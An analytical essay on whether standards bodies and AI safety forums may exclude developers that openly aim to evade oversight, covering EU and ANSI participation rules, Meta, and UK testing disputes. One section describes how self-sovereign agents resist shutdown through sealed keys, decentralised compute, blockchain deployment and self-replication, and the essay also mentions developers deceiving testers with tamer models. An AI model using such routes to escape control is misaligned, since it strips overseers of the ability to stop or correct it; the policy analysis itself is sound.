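# Whether standards bodies and safety forums may exclude AI developers who openly seek to evade oversight

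## Standards bodies, safety forums and what a seat in them gives

A standards body is an organisation that writes agreed technical or management rules. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A safety forum is a looser group in which AI developers, governments or outside experts share information about risks and agree on safety practice without issuing formal standards. These organisations write many of the tests, thresholds and procedures that regulators, evaluators and auditors use to check AI systems. They depend on developers for much of the knowledge they need, so companies routinely help write the rules for their own products. This arrangement is based on the assumption that companies accept some outside scrutiny, even if they dispute how much.

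Suppose a developer's chief executive announces that the company will keep its AI systems out of regulators' reach, and the company then applies to join a committee writing tests for those systems. Its engineers know the systems better than anyone else on the committee and could improve the tests. They would also read the drafts long before publication, argue over each threshold and perhaps vote on the result. Work on such tests is under way. At a February 2026 panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI policy for the Singapore government, put testing first among the subjects that need standards. Whether the committee may, or should, refuse the company depends a good deal on what sort of body the committee belongs to and what a seat on it would give.

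### Four kinds of body

Formal standards bodies have fixed procedures for reaching agreement. ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Roberts and Ziosi adopt this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. ISO and the IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The members are countries, each represented by a national standards organisation. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) counts 165 across the parent bodies. The national delegations have equal votes, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). A company therefore takes part in SC 42 by getting its employees onto a national delegation, rather than by joining in its own name.

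The European committees CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes standards for the EU's AI Act and also adopts suitable texts from SC 42. Experts join it by applying through their national standards bodies. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) draws on a wider mix of participants, though a disproportionate share come from the United States. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which wrote many of the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership. Anyone may join its mailing lists or its three meetings a year, as Mueller and Yoo describe, so it has no membership applications to refuse. None of these bodies can compel anyone to follow what it publishes.

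Industry forums are younger, and companies join them directly. The Frontier Model Forum is a small alliance of leading AI laboratories that works out safety and security practices for the most advanced models. MLCommons, a consortium whose members also come from outside industry, builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Their guidance binds nobody outside the group, but Roberts and Ziosi observe that it often serves the same purpose as a formal standard. It can also become one. At the February 2026 panel, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, said he wanted the practices that developers have converged on to "graduate into actual formal standards". Roberts and Ziosi propose that the older international bodies keep to well-established questions and leave detailed specifications for the newest systems to more agile partners. If the work is divided that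 way, the developer in the opening case will probably seek to join a forum before it tries SC 42.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that can make rules for its members and discipline them. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in the United States. With few exceptions, brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel them under the supervision of the federal securities regulator. Expulsion can therefore close a business. AI developers have no established counterpart to FINRA, and a laboratory that lost its place in the Frontier Model Forum could keep releasing models.

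AI safety institutes are state-backed technical bodies that test models and advise on standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* lists institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada as of August 2024, and describes plans for an international network of them. Governments hold the seats in such a network, and companies take part by submitting models for testing or by joining a consortium that an agency convenes. The institutes mostly produce guidance, whose binding force depends on the authority behind it. The European AI Office, which observers often class with the institutes, also supervises the application of the AI Act. An intergovernmental body can apply pressure without a statute, as the Financial Action Task Force does by using public lists to push countries to act against illicit finance. Narayanan, Seymour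 and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, recommended that the United States open talks in the G7 on an equivalent for AI.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The EU AI Act gives standards unusual legal weight. The Act sets requirements in general terms for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write the technical detail. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a "harmonised standard" cited in this way gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof onto the authorities. A provider may show compliance another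 way, but it then has to make the case itself.

The first standard to go through this process for the AI Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that providers that implement the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The duties for the kind of system that the ranking software company sells begin on 2 December 2027. If the company has implemented the standard, an authority that doubts its quality management will then have to show where the company falls short of Article 17.

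An international standard on nearly the same subject, ISO/IEC 42001, would not have given the company this protection. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had examined the standard and found that it and the Act are based on different ideas of risk. How a committee defines risk can therefore decide whether its standard has legal effect. The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a cited standard covers, and the current European work concerns high-risk systems. The general-purpose models that frontier laboratories build come under a separate code of practice, which is voluntary and carries no such presumption.

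In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law because of their legal effects, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue. The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes may stay closed. On that reading, a committee of experts can work out of public view on a text that may later count as law. The committee's decisions are also not purely technical, since the European Ombudsman pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would face "broader discretionary choices" about how much protection of safety and fundamental rights is enough.

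Buyers can make a standard matter without legislation. A government can write it into a tender, and a large firm can refuse suppliers that lack a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi expect this pressure to be weaker for AI than in sectors where a few dominant customers set terms, because AI models sell across the whole economy. Insurers can charge more or decline cover when a developer departs from accepted practice. In a negligence case, a court can use a published standard to judge whether the developer took reasonable care. Mueller and Yoo expect the need to settle responsibility after an AI system causes harm to help produce detailed specifications. World Trade Organization rules also add a little pressure by encouraging countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions.

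A seat on a standards committee is worth very little if nobody uses the standard. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who told them that few organisations adopt the international ones, though ISO/IEC 42001 was an exception. Laboratories have nevertheless become more interested in standards as laws have begun to rely on them. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind told the February 2026 panel that regulation already referred to standards that did not yet exist, and that a company that had invested little in the field now gave it the highest priority.

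### What a seat gives

A full seat gives its holder access to documents, a voice, a vote and eligibility for office. A restricted seat lacks at least one of these. Exclusion means having no seat, whether through refusal, suspension or expulsion. JTC 21 is a useful example of what each part of a seat gives in practice, because the Commission had to describe the committee's workings in some detail after a complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

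A seat on JTC 21 is the ordinary way to get its drafts and minutes early. The committee keeps them on a platform that requires a personal login, and CEN-CENELEC policy is that working documents should stay within the cooperating bodies. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it could not share the member list and minutes with the public, but that anyone could register with a national body and ask to take part to see them. Outsiders see a draft at the Public Enquiry, when any interested party may comment, but by then the committee has settled much of the structure. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a November 2026 request for more openness.

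A voice in a standards body matters because most decisions are choices of wording, made long before anyone votes. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominate the work of JTC 21. The Commission answered with a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the committee's list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. One of Corporate Europe Observatory's demands was that consultants disclose their clients.

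In the opening case, if the developer's engineer arrived through a national body, the other experts could not tell from the official list whom the engineer worked for, because it would not name the employer. In practice, the national body would decide whether to admit the engineer.

Voting gives a single company limited influence. In SC 42, national delegations vote, so a firm has to persuade the other members of its own delegation before it can change even one vote. The IETF does not decide by counting votes. A seat can also be useful without a vote. In JTC 21, seven Commission officials were registered as counsellors, who could attend meetings and explain the law but could not vote or take part in drafting. They used the position to spot problems that would later have blocked citation.

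Delay may be the most valuable thing a seat gives a company that wants no oversight. Formal committees work by consensus, and drafters have to deal with comments before a text can move on, so a persistent member can slow the work without winning a vote. JTC 21 did fall behind. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports two emergency measures from October 2025. A draft that did well at the Public Enquiry could be published without the usual Formal Vote, and small groups of experts already active in the committee would finish the texts. Both measures made it harder to obstruct from outside those groups and made a place inside them more valuable.

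In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that the recitals give the late arrival of standards as one reason. Even if nobody intended the delay, it shows what a member of a standards body could gain by obstructing its work. The new dates are fixed, so stalling a standard no longer postpones the duties by itself, but it still leaves regulators and honest providers without an agreed way to judge compliance.

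Holding office in a standards body gives influence over its agenda. The convenor of a working group runs its meetings and has a large say in when a text is ready. In JTC 21, an association for small businesses, Small Business Standards, holds the convenorship of the group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so a large developer's money does not automatically secure the post. A seat can also improve a company's reputation, though this benefit is harder to measure. JTC 21's conduct rules restrict participants from revealing who else took part, so a company has to publicise its own presence. A forum that publishes its membership does much more for a company's reputation, because customers and ministers see the company's name beside those of its more cautious competitors.

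A threat-sharing group exists to exchange confidential risk information, which hardly features in a committee like JTC 21. Developers in the group warn one another about attacks on their models, dangerous abilities found in testing and weaknesses not yet fixed. A member may have few votes to cast and no standard to delay, but it receives these warnings. The group works only while members trust one another not to leak or exploit them.

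Exclusion therefore does different damage in the two settings. A developer shut out of JTC 21 loses its early influence, but it can still comment at the Public Enquiry and use the finished standard like everyone else. The committee protects its text and timetable but loses some technical knowledge. A developer shut out of a threat-sharing group has no later chance to catch up. Its users may remain exposed to an attack that every other laboratory has already stopped, and the other members stop hearing about failures in the systems that outsiders can see least well. But the group keeps its secrets, which it could not take back once shared, from a company it has reason to distrust.

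The committee in the opening case falls between the two. Rebecca Weiss, who directs MLCommons, told the February 2026 panel that a benchmark consists of a taxonomy, a dataset and an evaluator that scores the answers. Wide criticism improves the taxonomy, even when some of it comes from a hostile developer, but the dataset loses much of its value once a developer can train a model on the questions. A committee could therefore restrict the company's seat rather than exclude it, by letting it debate the taxonomy but withholding the dataset.

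## What counts as openly seeking to evade oversight

The applicant in the opening case is unusually easy to classify because its chief executive has announced the company's intentions. Most companies that dislike a rule are vaguer. They call it foolish, promise to manage safety themselves, or decline to sign up to it. If a committee treated all of this as evasion and excluded these companies, it would soon have too few members who understand the technology.

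Oversight here means outside scrutiny of a developer and its systems by regulators, evaluators or auditors who have some power to demand change. A developer evades oversight by acting to put itself or its systems beyond that scrutiny, which is different from arguing that the rules should change. Six kinds of behaviour are easy to confuse:

| Behaviour | Example | Evasion? | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
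| Criticising rules or lobbying against them | A company asks a parliament to repeal a testing duty | No | Usually |
| Declining a voluntary code | A company refuses to sign and shows compliance another way | No | Usually |
| Lawful avoidance | A company keeps a training run just under the size at which extra duties begin | No, so long as an authority could still extend its rules to the system | Sometimes |
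| Covert deception of testers | A company submits a tamer model than the one it sells | Yes | No |
| A declared plan to put systems beyond any authority's reach | The opening case | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage of the body itself | A member corrupts the test data | Yes, if the purpose is to weaken scrutiny | Rarely |

Lobbying does not count as seeking to evade oversight, however hostile it becomes. A company that asks a parliament to abolish a testing duty is asking the body in charge to change the rule, and if parliament refuses, the company still has to submit its models for testing.

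Declining a voluntary code also doesn't change a developer's legal duties. Developers that sign the EU's code for general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

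Lawful avoidance is harder to classify. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. A laboratory that stops just short of the threshold avoids the extra scrutiny, but whoever set the threshold decided that smaller models could do without that scrutiny, and can lower the threshold later. Similarly, if a company moves to a country with lenient rules, the government there can tighten them, and the countries where the company sells its products can set conditions on sales.

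A workable dividing line between avoidance and evasion is whether some lawful authority could still enforce an order on the system if it decided to. Avoidance becomes evasion when a company chooses a location because no government could do so there, and deception when it presents one large training run as several small ones to hide the total from the regulator.

This definition excludes some behaviour that may be very harmful. Ten laboratories training models just below a badly set threshold could do more harm than one firm that publicly declares it will evade oversight. But the remedy for a bad threshold is to move it, and a standards committee that punished companies for obeying the law as written would itself be making law.

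Deceiving testers is evasion, because the testers believe they have examined the product when they have not. It isn't open, so a body that wants to act on it needs evidence of what the company did. Sabotage is also defined by conduct, because a member that leaks test questions or slips a weakness into a cryptographic standard has damaged the body's work even if it never announced an aim. Its motive may have been to hurt a competitor rather than to escape scrutiny.

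A developer's aims should also be distinguished from the behaviour of its AI systems. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by their AI agents. A developer that reports such an incident gives overseers information they need. An agent's escape from its test environment is evidence about the developer's controls, and perhaps its competence, but does not show that the developer wants to evade oversight.

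Under the strict definition, a developer openly seeks to evade oversight only when someone authorized to speak for it publicly declares a plan to put the developer or its systems beyond the reach of any authority that could demand change.

### What "openly" changes

A standards body can rarely prove on its own that a developer secretly plans to evade oversight, because it can't search the company's offices or compel its engineers to testify. If the chief executive announces the plan publicly, the body only has to confirm that the statement is genuine and means what it seems to mean.

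The developers that are easiest to identify are probably not the most dangerous. A company that wants to defeat a test has every reason to keep quiet, join the committee and behave pleasantly while it learns where the test is weak. A rule that excludes only companies that declare this aim leaves the quiet ones on the committee. It also gives later applicants a reason to hide the aim, so the committee loses the warning that an open declaration provides.

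The effect of penalising developers for declaring that they seek to evade oversight depends on why they declare it. A developer that is only being candid will respond to a penalty by keeping quiet, and will lose almost nothing by doing so. Some developers, however, would declare the aim to attract customers. A firm that sells agents no government can switch off has to advertise that feature, and would lose sales if it didn't. The rule could therefore keep catching such a firm even after everyone had learnt how it worked. A conventional laboratory with private doubts about regulators would mostly respond by wording its press releases more carefully.

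The definition should also be narrow so that members can speak candidly. When an executive admits to doubting that outside testers understand the company's models, the committee learns something useful about the testers or the company. Members would stop making such remarks if they thought they could lose their seats for them. Even a narrow definition leaves open whether a declared aim of evading oversight is enough by itself to justify exclusion.

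### When a declaration counts

A committee first has to check whether the statement came from someone who can commit the company, such as the chief executive, the board or the head of public policy. An engineer's online post does not commit the company, and neither does an investor's boast about its independence.

A journalist's summary of a developer's position does not count as a declaration either. In September 2026, ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) described Meta as arguing that no private or public entity should govern AI oversight. Taken literally, that comes close to rejecting oversight altogether. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) quotes a much milder statement from an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide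 coordination," he said, adding that each laboratory should take the time it needs when it finds a problem. A committee that relied on the summary would have attributed to Meta a position well beyond what Zuckerberg said.

The declaration also has to be specific. "AI should be free" is too vague, because people who say it may want anything from lower taxes to the abolition of the state. A company that says it will run its models on machines that no court can order it to shut down has identified the systems, the authority and the method. The company in the opening case is specific enough about whose authority it wants to escape, but the committee should ask how it plans to do so.

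Founders make large claims, often to raise money, and a plan with no staff, budget or code behind it may be only advertising. Spending, hiring and released software are better evidence than a speech. A committee should be able to point to something beyond the announcement, but it need not wait until the company has finished building, since exclusion would protect little by then.

Finally, the company may have withdrawn the statement. A retraction should meet the same conditions as the original statement, so it should come from someone with equal authority and address the same plan. It also has to match what the company does. If the chief executive apologises but the engineers carry on with the plan, the committee should give more weight to their work than to the apology.

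### Meta

Meta is the best real-world test of the definition because it has publicly refused or resisted several forms of oversight. In July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that it would not sign the EU code. He said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025) and objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

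Kaplan had the authority to speak for Meta, and his statement was specific, but it concerned a single voluntary document. The AI Act still applied to the company. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission was to gain the power to enforce those rules a year later, including by requesting information and by accessing or recalling models.

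Refusing to sign the EU code of practice may even have exposed Meta to closer attention. Signatories could reportedly expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). A company trying to evade the Commission's oversight would therefore have had some reason to sign.

In September 2026 Meta again differed from its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed his appeal within hours. Three days later Zuckerberg replied on X that competition and legal liability already gave each laboratory enough reason to act safely. According to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, he cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example. He also said that Meta already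 used independent evaluators in several areas, and called this "industry best practice".

So Zuckerberg was rejecting coordination among competitors while accepting some outside evaluation. The kind he had in mind is fairly weak, because a company that chooses its own evaluators can limit what they examine or stop using them. Meta has also sometimes been slow to accept government review. In June 2026, US officials were reportedly pressing the company to share its models (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). Such reluctance might count against a company seeking a position of trust on a committee, but it falls well short of a plan to put models where nobody can inspect them.

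Two weeks after his post on X, Zuckerberg signed a White House accord on AI safety with President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the accord, each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, including the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That principle is close to what Zuckerberg had been arguing. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, a much looser form of coordination than an agreed slowdown.

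The accord is voluntary. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The article also reports that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, and that Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

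The companies have since set deadlines for their promises. Meta was among the signatories that met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. CNA (2026) reports from the White House statement that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to announce, by the same day, a process for controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and would aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance.

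Meta's signature is only modest evidence that it accepts oversight. Meta hires the auditor, and its own board committee is responsible for seeing that it fixes any faults. Under the accord, no regulator can compel Meta to act on the auditor's findings. A firm that privately resented all scrutiny could sign such a document without giving up much. But the definition requires a declared plan to escape oversight, and Meta has declared none. It has criticised rules, declined a code and argued for doing safety work on its own terms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a joint safety body. If Meta applied to join, they could not fairly refuse it on the ground that it openly seeks to evade oversight.

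### The British testing dispute

Developers sometimes withhold a model from one overseer while showing it to another. The UK's AI Security Institute normally tests advanced models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, although similar bodies in the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* covers both episodes.

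In the later episode, if Politico's account is right, the two companies were following their own government's wishes. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". The models were to go through official testing in the United States first, so the companies did not escape scrutiny, although the British institute lost early access.

The reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1 are less clear. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, citing earlier Bloomberg reporting, says Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The refusal still does not meet the definition here, because American testers had seen the model and the British arrangement was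 voluntary. UK officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. If they were right, the problem concerns national ties, which a standards body should judge separately from a wish to avoid oversight.

The restriction did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express points out that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan avoided promising that the new arrangement would be permanent. A committee that had expelled OpenAI and Anthropic because of the September reports would have had to reconsider within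 about three weeks.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

No leading AI laboratory appears to have declared a plan that meets the strict definition. The closest cases are small projects that build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to run without an owner. Under the working definition in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), such an agent acts without real-time human supervision and obtains enough money or computing credit to keep itself running. It can also move or copy itself between computer systems, which makes it hard for any single actor to shut it down.

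*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how builders achieve this. An agent can contract with a decentralised computing network to use an AI model, so it need not depend on one company that could close its account. It creates its own cryptographic keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip. Nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can then extract the keys, inspect its internal state or sign in its place. The agent operates on a blockchain, where even the developers of a smart contract (a program that runs automatically) cannot recall it once it is live.

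The people who launch these agents mostly want to make money. Spore.fun, a project started in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts. The agents issue digital tokens to pay for their upkeep and create successor agents, some of which have died out under market pressure.

I think makers can aim to evade oversight even if their motive is something else, such as money. Someone who builds an unstoppable agent to get rich still aims to build an unstoppable agent, if making it unstoppable is part of the plan.

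A developer that chose the technology because it was cheap and never mentioned control is a different case, because the resistance to shutdown may be a by-product and the developer has stated no aim to judge.

Conway Research comes closest to declaring an intent to evade oversight. COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis, records that Conway Research promotes its open-source project, Automaton, as a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent". Conway Research claims that the agent can earn its own existence without needing a human. That claim does well on authority because it comes from the project's own publisher, and on resources because there is released code behind it.

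It does less well on specificity. "Sovereign" might mean that no government can stop the agent, or only that the agent has its own wallet and pays its own bills. Working without a human operator is also different from working beyond the reach of a court. The project's tagline is that an agent that cannot pay stops existing, so anyone who can cut off its income might still be able to stop it.

It may be possible to stop even agents that run on a blockchain. In 2016, people halted a rogue smart contract called The DAO, though *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that this took a contested change to the entire network. The definition in *Self-Sovereign Agent* likewise covers only shutdown by a single actor, so an agent could meet it and still be stopped by several actors together. But an authority that has to persuade a whole network to cooperate has very little practical power, and a developer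 who deliberately created that situation could not expect much credit because shutdown was still possible.

Open-source projects also make it harder to tell whose aim is at issue. Conway Research can speak for the software it releases, but not for a stranger who downloads and runs a copy. A message that an agent posts from its own social-media account also does not count as a statement by the people who built it. Conway Research's published claims fall just short of the definition. It would meet the definition if it announced that it had designed Automaton so that no court or regulator could stop it.

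## The right to take part in formal standards work

If a developer announced that it intended to evade oversight, a formal standards body would have less freedom to exclude it than a private club would. Governments rely on standards bodies partly because these bodies promise a hearing to everyone with a stake in the result. Several sets of rules support that promise, but most protect countries or national standards organisations, and few give a company any right of its own.

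### Who holds the right

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) protect countries. In November 2000 its Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Under the openness principle, an international standards body should admit the relevant bodies of every WTO member without discrimination. Those are usually national standards organisations, for which ISO/IEC (2019) recommends working practices that support the principles. A company that wanted to rely on the principles would have to persuade its government to complain that the standards body had mistreated the country.

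A standards body that ignores the six principles can lose influence. OMB (2020), the White House budget office, explains in its Circular A-119 that WTO rules favour international standards and that some US trade agreements use the principles to decide which standards count as international. A body that shut out whole countries would put the international status of its standards at risk. It would risk much less by refusing one company while admitting the national organisation of that company's home country.

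EU law mainly protects participation by national standards bodies and by groups that businesses tend to outnumber. Regulation 1025/2012 provides for small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers to be represented in European standards work. The EU funds one organisation for each interest to take part, but none of the four has a vote, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*.

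In 2022 the European Union amended the regulation so that only representatives of national standards bodies may take decisions on standards the Commission requests. The Commission should send its requests only to organisations that follow this rule. CEN and CENELEC (2023) explain that from 9 July 2023 these decisions belong to their members from the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The British Standards Institution still takes part in the European committees but has no deciding vote on these standards.

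Restricted seats are already normal in European standards work. A trade union expert, for example, can argue over every line of a draft standard for the AI Act but has no vote on it. Neither the original regulation nor the amendment appears to give a large AI developer a seat of its own.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Circular A-119 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. OMB defines the bodies that write such standards by five attributes: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Openness includes "meaningful opportunities to participate in standards development on a non-discriminatory basis". OMB had proposed to require those opportunities "at all stages", but dropped the phrase after many commenters worried about the burden.

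An agency choosing a standard must consider how far the body that wrote it had these attributes, and whether anything kept people from joining. An excluded company could therefore ask the agency not to use the standard. The request might worry the committee, but it would not get the company a seat, because the circular governs the internal management of the executive branch.

A company's best claim to take part in its own name comes from the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write standards and approves the results as American National Standards. The current rules are the January 2025 edition of ANSI's Essential Requirements. ANSI (2026) asked accredited organisations to confirm by 9 March that they complied with that edition, and warned that failing to reply might jeopardise their accreditation.

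Under ANSI (2025), any organisation, company, government agency or individual with a "direct and material interest" in a standard has the right to state a position and the reasons for it, have that position considered, and appeal. These rights do not include voting, which ANSI covers separately and which standards organisations have more room to limit.

### Interest, balance and dominance

Older editions of the ANSI rules opened participation to parties "directly and materially affected" by the work, while the 2025 edition opens it to "interested" parties. Both wordings concern the applicant's stake in the work, not its motives. An AI developer plainly has a stake in a test its models would have to take, and so does a hospital that would buy those models.

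A developer that plans to put its systems beyond every regulator still has a stake in a test it never intends to take, and a committee would have a weak argument if it claimed otherwise. The developer wants to avoid the test because the test would affect it, and customers or insurers could demand the results even where no regulator can.

The people who vote on a standard form its consensus body. ANSI forbids undue financial barriers to participation, and a standards organisation may not require voters to belong to another organisation. It also may not "unreasonably" restrict voting on the basis of technical qualifications "or other such requirements". A committee could try to argue that requiring voting members to accept outside oversight is a reasonable restriction. The text does not explicitly permit or forbid such a rule, so the outcome would depend on who heard the appeal.

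ANSI also sorts voters by interest. A standards organisation must consider at least three categories (producers, users and general interest) and can add others, such as labour, insurers or testing laboratories. ANSI's historical criteria, which serve as guidelines, are that no category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a body that deals with safety-related standards, or a majority on any other body. An unbalanced body must try to recruit from the missing groups, unless ANSI has approved a different formula for it.

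Suppose the committee in the opening case has 24 voting members and eight of them, exactly a third, are AI producers. If the company joins, producers will hold nine of 25 seats, or 36 per cent. The committee can restore the balance by recruiting two members from other categories, because nine of 27 is again a third.

Each organisation defines consensus in its own procedures. In ANSI's example, a majority of the body must cast a vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of the votes for or against must be in favour. If nine producers on a 27-member body oppose a draft and the other 18 members support it, the draft passes. If three of those 18 abstain, it fails, with 15 of 24 votes, or 62.5 per cent, in favour. Even under the one-third guideline, then, a united industry can block a safety standard if other members abstain. The company would have only one vote, and if every member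 voted for or against, it would need nine allies to block a draft.

A single member can still have too much power. ANSI prohibits dominance, which it defines as authority, leadership or influence that comes from "superior leverage, strength, or representation" and prevents fair consideration of other views. A company with only one vote might dominate a committee if, for example, the other members depended on it for access to the models they needed to try out their tests. But nobody has to check for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

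### Why standards bodies stay open

Openness brings in knowledge that a committee would otherwise lack. Mueller and Yoo favour private standards partly because the people closest to a technology help to write them. They concede that the interests of those with the deepest expertise often differ from the public's, but they warn against rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. In the opening case, the committee should compare how well it would work with and without the company, because equally expert engineers with no interest in the outcome may not be available.

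Openness also gives a standard legitimacy, which matters when compliance is voluntary. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said the international bodies' established procedures had earned them a generally strong reputation with governments and industry. An excluded company can tell its customers that its competitors wrote the test. But the public may have little faith in a safety test if a company that helped write it has promised to keep its own systems away from regulators. Legitimacy is therefore a much weaker argument for admitting such a company than for admitting an ordinary critic of regulation.

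Wide membership also protects against capture, meaning control of a rule-making body by the interests it should restrain, because more people have a reason to notice a biased draft. Removing one openly hostile company might even help the remaining large developers control the committee, if that company was the only one willing to challenge them.

The members' vigilance is especially important for technical tests. OMB advises federal agencies that mainly empirical measurement and testing methods will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. If a company has subtly weakened a test, the other committee members may be the last people to examine it closely.

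Finally, openness makes it harder for an excluded firm to claim under antitrust law that its rivals conspired against it.

### Who actually takes part

Open rules don't guarantee a balanced committee. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of the people involved in the European committee JTC 21. It found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
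| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. All four representatives of Chinese corporations worked for Huawei.

The researchers had no official list of members, so they searched LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name. They added people whom others had described as taking part, and a few more from conference profiles and similar pages. They could not confirm every claim of membership. The Commission told them the committee had more than 200 experts, so their count missed at least 57.

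The count may overstate the share of consultants, because a consultant can win clients by advertising committee work on LinkedIn, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of people were more likely than others to report their membership, but that seems too confident.

The Commission's March 2025 questionnaire suggested that industry did not supply most participants, perhaps partly because consultants with corporate clients could describe themselves as independent. But the Commission had also told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied the majority, and defended this as normal for highly technical work.

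Lists from national committees are better evidence, because a few national bodies publish them. On the British AI committee, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Industry also held more than half the places on the French committee, where civil society had 4 per cent. These committees settle the positions that national delegations take to JTC 21.

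Even an accurate list would not show who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Large companies can pay staff to do this for years. One non-profit expert said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

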